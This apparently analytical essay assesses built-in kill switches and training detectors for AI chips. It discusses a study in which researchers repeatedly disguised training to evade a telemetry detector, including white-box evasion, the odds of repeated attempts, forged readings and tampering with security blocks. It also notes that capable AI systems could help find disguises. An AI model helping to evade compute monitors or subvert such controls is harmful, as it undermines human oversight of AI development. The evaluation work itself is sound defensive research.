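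The halt itself would also reveal information about the model. Employees, the cloud company and perhaps the electricity supplier would notice if 29,000 chips stopped at once. If the limit was 10²⁶ FLOP, they could infer that the developer had used that much compute to train a model. With a capability limit, a halt would suggest that the model was close to being dangerous. The weights from just before the halt would probably still be in storage, and potential thieves would know that those weights were worth stealing.

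Finally, someone has to review possible mistakes. A developer who believed the trigger had stopped permitted work would want to see the evidence, and an authority would not restart the chips just because the developer asked. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but an automatic trigger acts before anyone can approve it. The trigger could encrypt its readings and store them for an appeal, but the people deciding the appeal would have to see those readings. If the trigger had read the model's weights or customers' queries, these people might see them too.

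## A test of training detection against disguised workloads

Telemetry reveals little about a model, but it is useful to a kill switch only if it still reveals training that someone is trying to hide. Earlier tests mostly did not include disguised workloads. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a detector that had learned the power pattern of training Llama language models also recognised the training of Qwen models, but the workloads were undisguised and ran on a single GPU. Training an image-recognition network produced a noticeably different pattern, so a detector may have to learn several kinds of training.

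Rahman and Tajdari built a training detector and then tried over five rounds to get training past it. They published the results in June 2026 and presented them at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would restrict training but allow inference, which requires being able to tell the two apart.

### How the detector works

The detector uses nine readings, taken once a second, including how busy the processor and memory are and physical measurements such as power draw. Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 117 GPU-hours of these readings over 1,404 runs of various programs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip.

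| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Other work, such as simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idling | 185 |

The detector divides the readings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 figures for each window. Some are simple averages, and others describe how the readings change, such as how regularly the power draw rises and falls. A random forest then combines the results of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the figures, into a probability that the chip is training. A weighted sum of the same figures would be easier to build into a chip, but it was right only 89.8% of the time.

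The random forest was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training workloads and misclassified 3.06% of other workloads as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference, so a trigger based on this detector could act quickly.

With undisguised workloads, a detector trained on recordings from eight of the GPU models was also more than 99% accurate on the ninth, which was not in its training data. This matters for a detector built into the chip, because the manufacturer would have to install it before anyone had much experience with the new model. The training recordings had to come from a variety of GPUs, though. A detector trained on a single consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

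The 98.2% includes nearly all the disguised runs, which makes the result look better than it is. Rahman and Tajdari tested the detector only on runs excluded from its training data, but that data usually included other runs with the same disguise. A real evader would look for a disguise absent from that data.

### Five rounds of disguises

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector. They ended up with 20 families of disguise, which manipulated how busy the chip looked, reduced memory use, imitated other work, mixed training with inference, divided training among GPUs, or exploited knowledge of the detector.

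The table shows how much of the disguised training the detector caught at three stages. The first is before it had trained on any disguises from that round, and the second is after it had trained on all of them. For the third, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, trained the detector on the others, and tested it on the missing one.

| Round | Before retraining | Disguises it had trained on | Unseen disguises |
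|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | at least 99.6% |
| 5, white-box | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

New disguises often worked until the detector was trained on them. This is encouraging for a cloud company, which can update its detector whenever it likes. But retraining requires recordings of the disguised workloads, correctly labelled as training. Rahman and Tajdari had these recordings because they had created the disguises themselves. A regulator would have them only if the disguise had already failed or its own staff had invented the same one.

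Updates also wouldn't reach stolen chips without an internet connection, which are the main target of an automatic switch. Such a chip would keep the detector it had when it disappeared, while the evader could try new disguises for years. For these chips, the first column may be a better guide than the last, because the detector in the last column had usually trained on related disguises from the same round.

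Average detection rates understate this weakness because an evader wouldn't choose a family at random. The detector caught 95.2% of unseen disguised training, averaged over the 18 families that required no white-box knowledge, and 92.2% over all 20. But it caught less than 90% for five of the 20, and only 59% for the most effective family that required no white-box knowledge.

### Training on several GPUs

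The detector performed best on training spread over several GPUs, catching at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari consider this the most relevant case, because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. They think the exchange of data between chips produces additional signs of training that an evader has to hide. None of the nine readings measures traffic on the fast links between GPUs, so the detector presumably picks it up indirectly, perhaps from regular changes in power draw.

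The 99.6% figure is based on fairly limited evidence from four families of multi-GPU disguise, with six variants in all, on machines with up to eight GPUs. The white-box disguises were tested a round later and belonged to separate families, so the study doesn't show what an evader could do with both several GPUs and full knowledge of the detector.

Some disguises were easier to detect with a power meter at the wall than with sensors inside the GPU. For 49 of the workloads, Rahman and Tajdari also measured the power that the whole desktop computer drew from the wall. Apart from the GPU, the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. Under four of the disguises it used 180 to 230 watts, because they kept its main processor busy. Sensors inside the GPU could not detect this increase.

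### An evader who knows the detector

In the fifth round, the evader had full access to the round-four detector and could work out exactly what it would miss. The best white-box disguise evaded that detector 94% of the time, hence the 6% in the table.

The more often quoted detection rates of 43–87% are for a detector that had since been trained on other white-box disguises, and the evader had not studied this new version. The rate was lowest, at 43%, for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a few of a model's weights, and was 87% for disguised training of all the weights. The weakness may therefore matter more for limits on adapting existing models, such as the lower threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, than for limits on building new ones.

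Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box case "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. That seems fair for a detector on a rented chip, but when the evader owns the chip, the white-box case is close to the normal situation, because the evader already has the detector and can study it for as long as necessary. Rival governments would also want to inspect any detector that could switch off their chips, so an international agreement would probably make the design public.

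More optimistically, each white-box round may make the next one harder, and the rise from 6% to 43% for the hardest cases gives this some support. Rahman and Tajdari leave the question open and call for more white-box rounds to find out whether the detector keeps improving or whether an evader who knows how it works can always avoid detection.

Tests with a current probe outside the chip had better results, but against less determined evaders. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* trained a detector on three kinds of disguise and tested it on a fourth, rotating through all four. In three of the four cases, the detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training. In the other case, which again involved light fine-tuning, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detected the brief drop in power during a weight update raised this to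 at least 98%. But the rule was added after the disguises were designed, and nobody tried to design a disguise against it. The evaders in Kimpson's test did not adapt to the detector either.

### Does physics favour the detector?

Rahman and Tajdari believe the defender has a lasting advantage, mainly because of the energy that training requires. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, and the extra computation uses energy. An evader can spread this energy use over time or train less, but can't skip the backward pass and still learn from the data. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call the chip's power draw an "involuntary witness" and expect it to become more important as evaders learn to disguise everything else.

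Training is hard to distinguish from inference because telemetry doesn't include the number of tokens. Training a model on one million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as running inference with it on three million, so high energy use could come from either training or serving many customers.

Variation in the energy used per operation makes this worse. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a 25-fold range overall and a twofold range among 16-bit operations. This variation can easily hide a threefold difference in computation.

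The detector makes little use of total energy to separate training from inference. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use, one random forest identifies AI work, and a second distinguishes training from other AI work. They withhold the absolute levels of power and memory use from the second forest because an evader could imitate the levels typical of inference. The second forest therefore relies on how the readings vary over time. Training tends to have a recognisable rhythm, but physics does not require it to keep that rhythm when someone is willing to train less efficiently.

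The physical argument is more convincing as a claim that any disguise makes training less efficient. A chip has limited time and energy, and whatever goes into disguising the workload is unavailable for training.

### What a disguise costs

Rahman and Tajdari say that the cost of hiding makes it uneconomic at frontier scale, but they didn't measure that cost. The outside-probe test did. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. To finish in the same time, an evader would need between

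1 ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 1.4 and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.69) ≈ 3.2

times as many chips.

A simulation found overheads of a similar size for a whole data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect a large training run from the building's power meter by looking for the rhythm produced as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging data, about once a second. Of eight kinds of disguise, only one hid a large share of the five-minute readings from their detector, and only in extreme forms. This disguise didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each token. In experiments with a small language model, it took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

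That might deter a company, but someone with stolen chips and no deadline could train for longer. Better algorithms would also help offset the overhead of the disguise. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, about nine months of progress would make up for even the 267% overhead.

### What 3% of false alarms would mean

The false alarm rate of 3.06% sounds low, but a switch in every chip would check a very large number of chips. If a million chips were all doing permitted work, a single check of each would produce

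1,000,000 × 0.0306 = 30,600 wrong verdicts

The rate almost certainly applies to each 30-second window, because the detector classifies windows individually and the results come from 26,496 of them. Rahman and Tajdari mention "held-out runs" when they report the rate, but that describes how they separated the recordings used to train the detector from those used to test it. A chip would therefore face the same risk at every check, and the cumulative risk would keep growing unless the trigger combined several classifications before acting.

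Real violations would be hard to find among so many false alarms. Suppose 29,000 of the million chips were secretly used for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, without any disguising of the workload. At its overall rates, the detector would flag about 28,700 of them, along with about 29,700 of the other 971,000 chips, so more than half of the flags would be false.

The errors would probably not be spread evenly either, because some kinds of permitted work look much more like training than others. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups, mostly inference, on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. For 35% of them, the ratio was in the range typical of training. One of the closest matches was a language model reading a prompt, so the detector can't rely on a simple ratio and needs patterns over time.

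Kimpson tested two published detectors from the outside-probe study on his own recordings. The one trained on disguises classed every window of prompt reading as training. The other, trained only on undisguised work, made this mistake in 2.4% of windows but completely missed one kind of hidden training. Both detectors were developed on a different set-up, and they might perform differently there. Still, the result shows that training a detector to catch disguises can make it mistake ordinary work for training, and that a detector with an acceptable average false-alarm rate could raise almost constant alarms for one group of customers.

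The rate for Rahman and Tajdari's detector in a real data centre is unknown. They say they didn't record several common types of work, including inference for many users at once, large data-processing jobs and predictive analytics.

### A report or a halt

Whether 3% is tolerable depends on whether an alarm leads to an inspection or a halt. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. His monitor also raised the alarm on a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them. An inspector could establish afterwards that no model had changed.

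An automatic halt causes damage before anyone can investigate, and a job that needs many chips may fail when one of them stops. Owners who had lost work this way a few times would have a strong reason to remove the switch, even if they never wanted to train anything forbidden.

Requiring a higher probability before the detector reports training would reduce false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training might prefer a low threshold and a cloud company a high one. A kill switch would need a very high threshold, because reducing the 30,600 wrong verdicts to ten would require a false alarm rate of 0.001%, about 3,000 times lower than in the test. They don't report how much disguised training the detector would still catch at that threshold. They also have too few recordings to confirm such a low rate, which would produce about one error in 100,000 permitted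 windows. They had 26,496 windows of all kinds.

The trigger could also throttle the chip first and stop it completely only after confirmation. That would make a higher false alarm rate tolerable, but real training could run longer before the chip stopped.

### From training to too much training

The detector shows only whether a chip is training a model. The training runs in the test included a small image-recognition network, which takes minutes to train on one GPU, and language models with up to 70 billion weights. The detector gives the same result for both, with no estimate of how much computation the run has used or what the model can do.

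All the runs were tiny by the standards of compute thresholds. Even if every chip in the experiment had performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second throughout, the total would have been

117 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about one 24,000th of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. This is plausible, but they tested only one machine at a time, and machines in a cluster communicate over different connections from those between the GPUs inside each machine.

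They also limited the disguises to what an evader can do with PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. Someone who wrote the chip's programs from scratch would have more control over its behaviour. The recordings include no chips from AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei, which would need their own readings and tests.

The test's largest assumption is that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari did not let the evader forge readings, replay old ones or replace the detector, and they say their result depends on hardware that prevents this. Monfared and colleagues designed their timing and memory probes for chips without such protection, but did not test them on disguised training.

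If its readings were trustworthy, the detector could enforce a ban on all unlicensed training. That rule would be much broader than any compute threshold now in force, since even a student fine-tuning a small model would need permission. To allow small runs and stop large ones, the trigger would also need a total count of operations across the chips.

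## What repeated attempts do to the odds

A detector that catches most disguised training may still lose to someone who keeps trying. If each new disguise has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n disguises works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the 2026 test of disguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari found an average evasion rate of 6.2% for the 14 single-GPU families of disguise that required no white-box knowledge. At that rate, an evader would have even odds of success after 11 attempts and a 90% chance after 36.

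One successful disguise could work on any number of chips, because it is software and should work against every copy of the same trigger. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* made this point in February 2021 about Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. The limit was in the driver, so miners had to hack only one driver to remove it from every card of that model. Someone who attacks a chip's circuits instead has to repeat the work on each chip.

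### What counts as a success

The 6.2% is the average share of disguised training that the detector missed, not the chance that a new disguise will work. The detector missed nothing in six of the 14 families and 41% in the worst.

p therefore depends on how much of the training the evader has to hide. Three of the 14 families hid at least a tenth of it. If that were enough, p would be 3/14, and three attempts would give slightly better than even odds of success. None hid as much as half, so the test gives no usable estimate of p for an evader who needs to hide that much.

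The average also matters less than the best disguise, because an evader who had tested all 14 families would use the one that hid 41%. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system detects violations about as well as its weakest part, since a rational evader will choose that part. They assume the evader has no reason to prefer another route, and they ignore the option of spreading small violations over several weak points.

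### The calculation that favours the detector

A training run lasts for weeks and has to pass every check during that time. The most successful white-box disguise had a 57% chance of passing one check by a detector that had been trained on other white-box disguises. If ten checks were independent, the chance of passing them all would be

0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

With a check every 30 seconds, ten checks take five minutes. A day has 2,880 checks, so even a disguise with a 0.1% risk of detection per check would have a 5.6% chance of lasting a day.

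Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely for honest owners. With a false alarm rate of 3.06% and independent errors, 27% of chips doing permitted work would set off the detector at least once in ten checks, and about 98% would do so within an hour. A trigger that acted on the first alarm would soon stop nearly every chip, so it has to combine the results of many checks before it acts.

Kimpson and colleagues tried this in their simulation of a data centre's power meter. Their detector gives each five-minute window a score, and the test combines the scores as follows:

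1. It compares the score with those of 5,000 windows from a data centre without a large training run, and calculates the share s of them that scored at least as high.
2. It converts the share into a factor, 1 ÷ (2√s).
3. It multiplies the factors of all the windows so far, and raises the alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

A window in the middle of the normal range has s = 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough for an alarm. Without a large training run, the factors average about 1, and the product seldom grows large. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the test raised three false alarms.

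The test was also good at catching disguised runs. One disguise hid 55% of the five-minute windows, but the test caught 68% of those runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. The best disguise hid 73% of the windows, and the test caught 44% of those runs within an hour and 87% within a day.

### Why the checks are not independent

With the best disguise, 13% of runs lasted the day. Hardly any would have if every window had had an independent 27% chance of exposing it.

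The reason is that each simulated run kept its own basic rhythm all day, and the disguise worked much better at some rhythms than at others. Runs with about 0.9 to 1.3 weight updates per second set off the detector in only 1% to 7% of windows, compared with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the 26 runs that lasted the day, 25 produced so little evidence that this test would not have caught them however long it ran. The 73% is an average across runs that were almost undetectable and runs that were easy to catch.

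An evader who knew this would try to give the real run one of the safer rhythms. Their choice is limited, because the rhythm depends on the size of the model, the batch size and the hardware. But once a disguise has passed many checks, it will probably pass the next one for the same reason.

Detection results are also correlated across chips. The chips in a 29,000-chip run execute much the same program, so a disguise that gets past the detector on one will probably get past the detectors on most of them. The run therefore doesn't face 29,000 independent chances of being caught.

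### What happens after a failure

An evader's attempts are not independent either. Disguises often resemble one another, and Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught every disguise it had been trained on and most related ones. If the authority learns of a failed attempt, it can retrain the detector and make the next attempt harder, but the next attempt gets easier if only the evader learns from the failure.

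The number of attempts therefore matters less than what follows each failure. Suppose that every failure has a probability q of ending the evader's project, perhaps because the police arrive or the cloud company closes the account. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p = 6.2%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the project | Chance of eventual success |
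|---|---|
| 100% | 6% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 0% | 100% |

A tenant is near the top of the table because the cloud company knows who paid for the job, can keep the telemetry, and may use it to retrain the detector. An owner with an offline chip is near the bottom because nobody else sees the failure.

How much the evader learns also makes a large difference. The best new disguise escaped the previous round's detector 29% of the time in the fourth round, but 94% in the white-box round.

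A halt may set the evader back only a few hours. Developers regularly save the weights during training, so an evader whose chips stopped could restart from the last saved copy with a different disguise. The 0.4% calculation assumes that one detection ends the training run for good. That would be true if inspectors took the chips away, but not if the switch only stopped the current job.

### Rehearsing on a purchased chip

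Before starting the real run, an owner could legally buy one chip, disconnect it from the internet and test disguises on it. A disguise would have worked if the chip didn't halt. If the trigger took 30 seconds to classify a workload, 36 attempts would take 18 minutes of computing time, although inventing 36 disguises would take much longer.

If the chip accumulated evidence for a day before triggering, each full rehearsal would take a day. But an owner with a hundred chips could run a hundred rehearsals at once, and anyone with a copy of the detector could apply it to recordings from an ordinary GPU, without a chip that contained the trigger. Rahman and Tajdari published their detector so that other people would try to defeat it. This should improve the detector, but it also shows how easily people can practise against a known one.

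The evader might also have help from AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that current ideas for detecting large training runs are unlikely to withstand subversion by highly capable AI systems. Searching for disguises seems well suited to automation, because the detector gives immediate feedback on every attempt.

### Why the detector could not stay secret

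Governments that don't trust each other would each insist on inspecting the detector to check that it detected only what the treaty prohibited and had no hidden commands. An evader would therefore not need to steal it.

Designers of such systems accept this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for an open-source device that outsiders can check for surveillance or control back doors. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows their detector, its settings and its alarm threshold, and that only the random noise in the meter is unpredictable. For a treaty, the white-box results are therefore the ones to plan for, and the 6.2% figure is too optimistic.

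Cryptographers routinely publish their methods, which does little harm because the security depends on a secret key. Petrie's main security blocks, which store only a public key, follow the same principle. A training detector has no secret key, and its security depends on whether training can be made to look like permitted work. Anyone with a copy of the detector can investigate that.

A domestic regulator could more easily keep the detector secret by giving it only to a few cloud companies, which would run it on their own machines, and by replacing it often. Tenants would then have to learn from their failed attempts, each of which the company could see. But if the detector is built into every chip, any owner could examine it, so it is unlikely to stay secret.

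### Secret checks

Auditors often compensate for a published method by keeping the time and place of their checks secret. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer of an AI company checks a random sample of its computations. If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work and the customer checks ten, the chance of finding at least one bad block is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The company has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which blocks the customer will check. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) extends the idea to blocks with unequal chances of being checked, so a verifier can check the most valuable parts of a training run more often without doing more checks overall.

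Checking at random times works well when each check gives a definite answer, for instance because the verifier can repeat the calculation. It is less useful for a training detector, which can already check every window with almost no overhead. The detector's problem is that its answers may be wrong, and random timing would not make them more accurate.

The chip could instead pick one of several detectors at random each hour. If it had 20 and a disguise worked against all but one, the disguise would have a 95% chance of lasting an hour but only a 29% chance of lasting a day. However, running all 20 at once would catch it immediately, so choosing at random mainly saves computing power. An owner could also rehearse until a disguise worked against all 20.

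Secrecy is more useful outside the chip, where an owner can't rehearse. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends inspections at short notice and points out that finding a single site may expose a whole distributed run. Suppose an evader divided a run among 400 sites to stay below a limit on cluster size. If each had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors found at least one would be

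1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Here, using more sites increases the evader's risk, because each one is another chance of discovery. Some distributed training methods can continue after losing a site, so the paper also recommends coordinating the inspections.

### Limits on guesses

A chip could limit the number of attempts, as a bank card does by locking after a few wrong PINs. Petrie's non-cryptographic security blocks instead impose a delay between guesses. At one guess per second, the 2²⁵ (about 33 million) guesses needed to forge a licence for one block would take about a year, and success would open only that block.

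The delay works because each guess is very unlikely to be right. At one attempt per second, an evader with a 6.2% chance each time would succeed after 16 seconds on average. A realistic check takes longer, but no tolerable delay would make up for the difference between a chance of one in 16 and one in 33 million.

Permanently locking a chip after a certain number of alarms would also lock chips doing permitted work, because some alarms are false. With a limit of ten alarms, such a chip would lock after about 330 checks on average, or less than three hours. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.001%, it would lock after an average of 347 days. An evader could spread 36 attempts over four chips and sacrifice those, a small loss for someone who wants to unlock 10,000.

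### Penalties

A fine or a prison sentence could make even promising attempts unattractive. If a failure always led to punishment, an attempt would be a bad bet when

penalty > gain × p ÷ (1 − p)

If p is 6.2%, the penalty would have to exceed only about 7% of the gain. If p is 57%, as with the best white-box disguise, the penalty would have to exceed 1.3 times the gain, and if p is 94%, almost 16 times.

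*Trusting What You Cannot See* similarly argues that a single detected fraud can permanently destroy customers' trust in a company. This is a strong deterrent for cloud companies and large developers, which have a great deal to lose.

Detecting failed attempts doesn't help much with the owners the automatic switch is meant for. A device that protects privacy by sending nothing out cannot report a failed attempt, so someone who practices bypassing the switch in a warehouse risks losing only the chip.

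### The cost in lost speed

A disguise requires extra computation throughout the run, unlike a rehearsal. The best disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation needed 93% more computation, so a run that would otherwise take 29,000 chips would need about 56,000 to finish in the same time.

Slowing training down more doesn't necessarily hide it better. When Kimpson and colleagues inserted random pauses between weight updates, a version that made training take 159% longer hid 24% of the windows, while one that made it take 375% longer hid 12%.

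Repeated attempts can reduce the extra computation a disguise requires, though. The study's first successful disguise hid 55% of the windows and required 267% more computation. Kimpson and colleagues then tried a second form of the same idea, which hid 73% and required 93% more. Adjusting the training settings to the disguise reduced the extra computation to 81%. All these figures come from a model with only 30 million weights, so they may be quite different for a frontier model. But if two attempts by the defenders improved the disguise this much, a determined evader could probably manage with less extra computation than the study reports.

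Defenders can also benefit from a second attempt. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, for example, added a rule to catch disguised light fine-tuning. The disguise reduced training speed by 34% to 69%, depending on the model, so an evader could look for a model that it slowed less.

### A fixed rule or a trusted updater

The manufacturer could build the detector permanently into the chip's circuits. No owner could then replace it with a weaker one, and no authority could secretly change what it looked for. But nobody could retrain it on new disguises either, and retraining accounted for much of the success of Rahman and Tajdari's detector. A disguise that evaded the fixed detector once would keep working for the rest of the chip's life.

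Someone has to issue updates for an updatable detector, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes firmware protections that would help secure them. The chip would run only firmware with a valid signature and would reject versions older than the one it already had, so an owner couldn't return to a detector with a known weakness. An update would also need approval from enough of the parties named in advance.

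In David Dalrymple's original idea for such devices, the rules would include limits on future rules. For example, according to Petrie and colleagues, no later update could make the chips report on their owners. The idea also assumed that the device had no software bugs and that nobody could physically tamper with it. Petrie and colleagues dropped some of these assumptions to get a design they could build.

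A group of rival states would have to agree on every update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers approval by consensus or by a large majority, and updates that expire so that everyone stays up to date. Consensus protects each state from a hostile update, but a state that has found a good disguise could also veto the update that would stop it. Under majority approval, a rule could apply to a state's chips even though that state had rejected it.

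The approvers would also need evidence that an update was necessary, which means showing them the new disguise. Some of them might use it before the update reached their chips. If the members could not agree before the old update expired, they would have to extend it despite its weakness or let the chips revert to the rules that applied without it.

A possible compromise is to put the parts that need no learning, such as the public key and the rule for approving updates, in permanent circuits and keep the detector in firmware. This would limit who could change the detector, but the owners would still have to trust those people to change it when necessary and leave it alone otherwise.

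### The mining limiter of 2021–22

Nvidia's limiter, which roughly halved the speed of Ethereum mining on gaming cards, faced both repeated attempts to bypass it and the problem of a trusted updater. Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before the first card with it, the RTX 3060, went on sale.

Nvidia itself was the first to break the limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that in March 2021 the company released a developer driver that allowed mining at full speed. Nvidia said the driver had inadvertently included internal code that removed the limiter in some configurations, and withdrew the driver. It released a revised limiter in May. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, cards shipped from the middle of that month required the new driver and could not use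 the faulty one. The change did not affect cards Nvidia had already sold.

The revised version lasted longer. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that in August 2021 the mining-software company NiceHash announced a way to reach 70% of full speed, and that in May 2022 it announced full speed on all but two of the affected models, which others confirmed. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the second announcement to 7 May. Soon afterwards, NiceHash's software reached 90% on the remaining two models, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

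By then there was little time left to profit from it. Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. In October Nvidia released a driver without the limiter and didn't mention the change in its release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that in a test on another cryptocurrency with nearly the same algorithm, the driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 to 103 million calculations per second.

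The revised limiter worked fairly well as a delay. It kept most cards below full mining speed for about a year, and Ethereum mining lasted only four months after that. A training switch would have to hold for as long as the chip was useful, and a year's delay would help much less against someone who could wait.

The miners had all the advantages of owning the chip. They lost nothing when an attempt failed, Nvidia didn't see their attempts, and they could tell immediately from the mining speed how well each one had worked. They also had a large public market for the result, which a secret AI project would not have. But such a project would need only one disguise for its own use.

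## Protecting the sensor and the switch from the chip's owner

An owner who can forge a chip's readings doesn't need to disguise training. If the detector receives readings from a chatbot service while the chip trains a model, even a perfect detector will correctly classify those readings as inference, and the training will continue.

If g is the chance that the readings are genuine and d is the share of training that the detector recognises, the chance of catching a training run is

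g × d

If the chip's owner had a 50% chance of successfully forging the readings, Rahman and Tajdari's detector would catch only 49% of training instead of 98.9%. It would catch none if the forgery always worked.

### Three guarantees

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that the hardware would have to guarantee before their detector could work on an owner's chips:

1. Software cannot alter the readings. The detector gets them through a protected path, such as firmware whose signature the chip has checked. Otherwise, anyone with enough control over the software could return invented values.
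2. The chip signs its messages with a key built into the hardware, so nobody can substitute the readings of a permitted job on the way to the verifier. Each message also contains a nonce, which prevents the owner from passing off old readings as new.
3. The chip verifies the monitoring program at start-up, including the detector itself and the code that prepares its data. Otherwise, the owner could install a version that classes everything as inference.

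Some of these protections already exist. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and checks its firmware's signature when it starts. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and the RAND Corporation found that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

A check at start-up also shows only that the right program is running, not that it is free of bugs. Ansari's cautionary example is SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs, in which researchers have repeatedly found new weaknesses.

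The second guarantee is the hardest to provide for an automatic switch. Rahman and Tajdari consider messages sent to a verifier outside the chip, but in an automatic switch, messages would go from the sensor to the detector and then to the off-switch, all inside a chip the owner holds. A sensor that signs its readings needs a secret key, which the owner can try to extract. Petrie's main security blocks store only a public key, so the sensor may be harder to protect than the switch.

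Even with all three guarantees, the owner still has some influence over the readings. For instance, the owner controls the cooling, so an accurate temperature reading partly reflects the owner's choices. The detector has to cope with this kind of disguise.

### Classes of tampering

Petrie lists the main attacks on a built-in off-switch, with countermeasures for each. The table leaves out the reuse of old licences, which the nonces prevent.

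| Class of attack | Countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Using only parts of the chip that no security block controls | Auditing the layout so that every path passes through several blocks |
| Disturbing the chip so that a check goes wrong | Circuits that detect the disturbance and reset the allowance, and checks at random times |
| Editing the circuits | Placing the security transistors right beside essential ones, duplicate counters, shielded locations and sealed enclosures |
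| Extracting secrets by probing the chip or measuring its power draw | Storing no secrets, or a different one in each block, and making timing and power draw independent of the data |
| Adding a back door during design or manufacture | Auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips |

The small scale of modern chips also helps, because their features are finer than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

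These countermeasures are plausible, but nobody has been able to test them because there is no finished chip. In a report that came out of a 2024 workshop that included hardware-security researchers, O'Gara, Petrie and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

### How much redundancy helps

Every bypass of one of Petrie's security blocks risks damaging the chip, and with thousands of blocks the small risks add up. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the attacker has to bypass half of them, and each bypass has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip in working order. The chance that the chip survives is

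0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The attacker would have to start with about 1.5 million chips to end up with 10,000 working ones. If each bypass took an hour, just 10,000 chips would take one machine 5,700 years. The 99.9% and one-hour figures are guesses, but they show why Petrie expects redundancy to favour the defender.

Ansari doubts that blocks of 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist power measurements and deliberate disturbances, and that circuitry takes up space and power. This objection is partly right. Petrie's main block has no secrets, which are the main thing power measurements are useful for extracting. But it would still need protection against disturbances, and some of Petrie's alternative blocks do store secrets. Space is probably not the main difficulty, since blocks five times as large would still take up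 only 2.5% of an H100's transistors, but the design work might be.

The more serious weakness is that the calculation treats every block as a separate problem. If all the blocks are copies of one circuit, they share its mistakes. With a chance c that the design contains a flaw the attacker can find and use on every block, the chance of unlocking a chip becomes

c + (1 − c) × 0.007

With c at 1%, the result is 1.7%. Adding more blocks could reduce the second part to almost nothing, but the total would never fall below 1%. A shared flaw would also unlock every chip of that design at once.

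Petrie's mixture of block types would limit the damage from any one flaw. Using several physical layouts of the same block might also do this, but either approach would give the manufacturer more designs to check.

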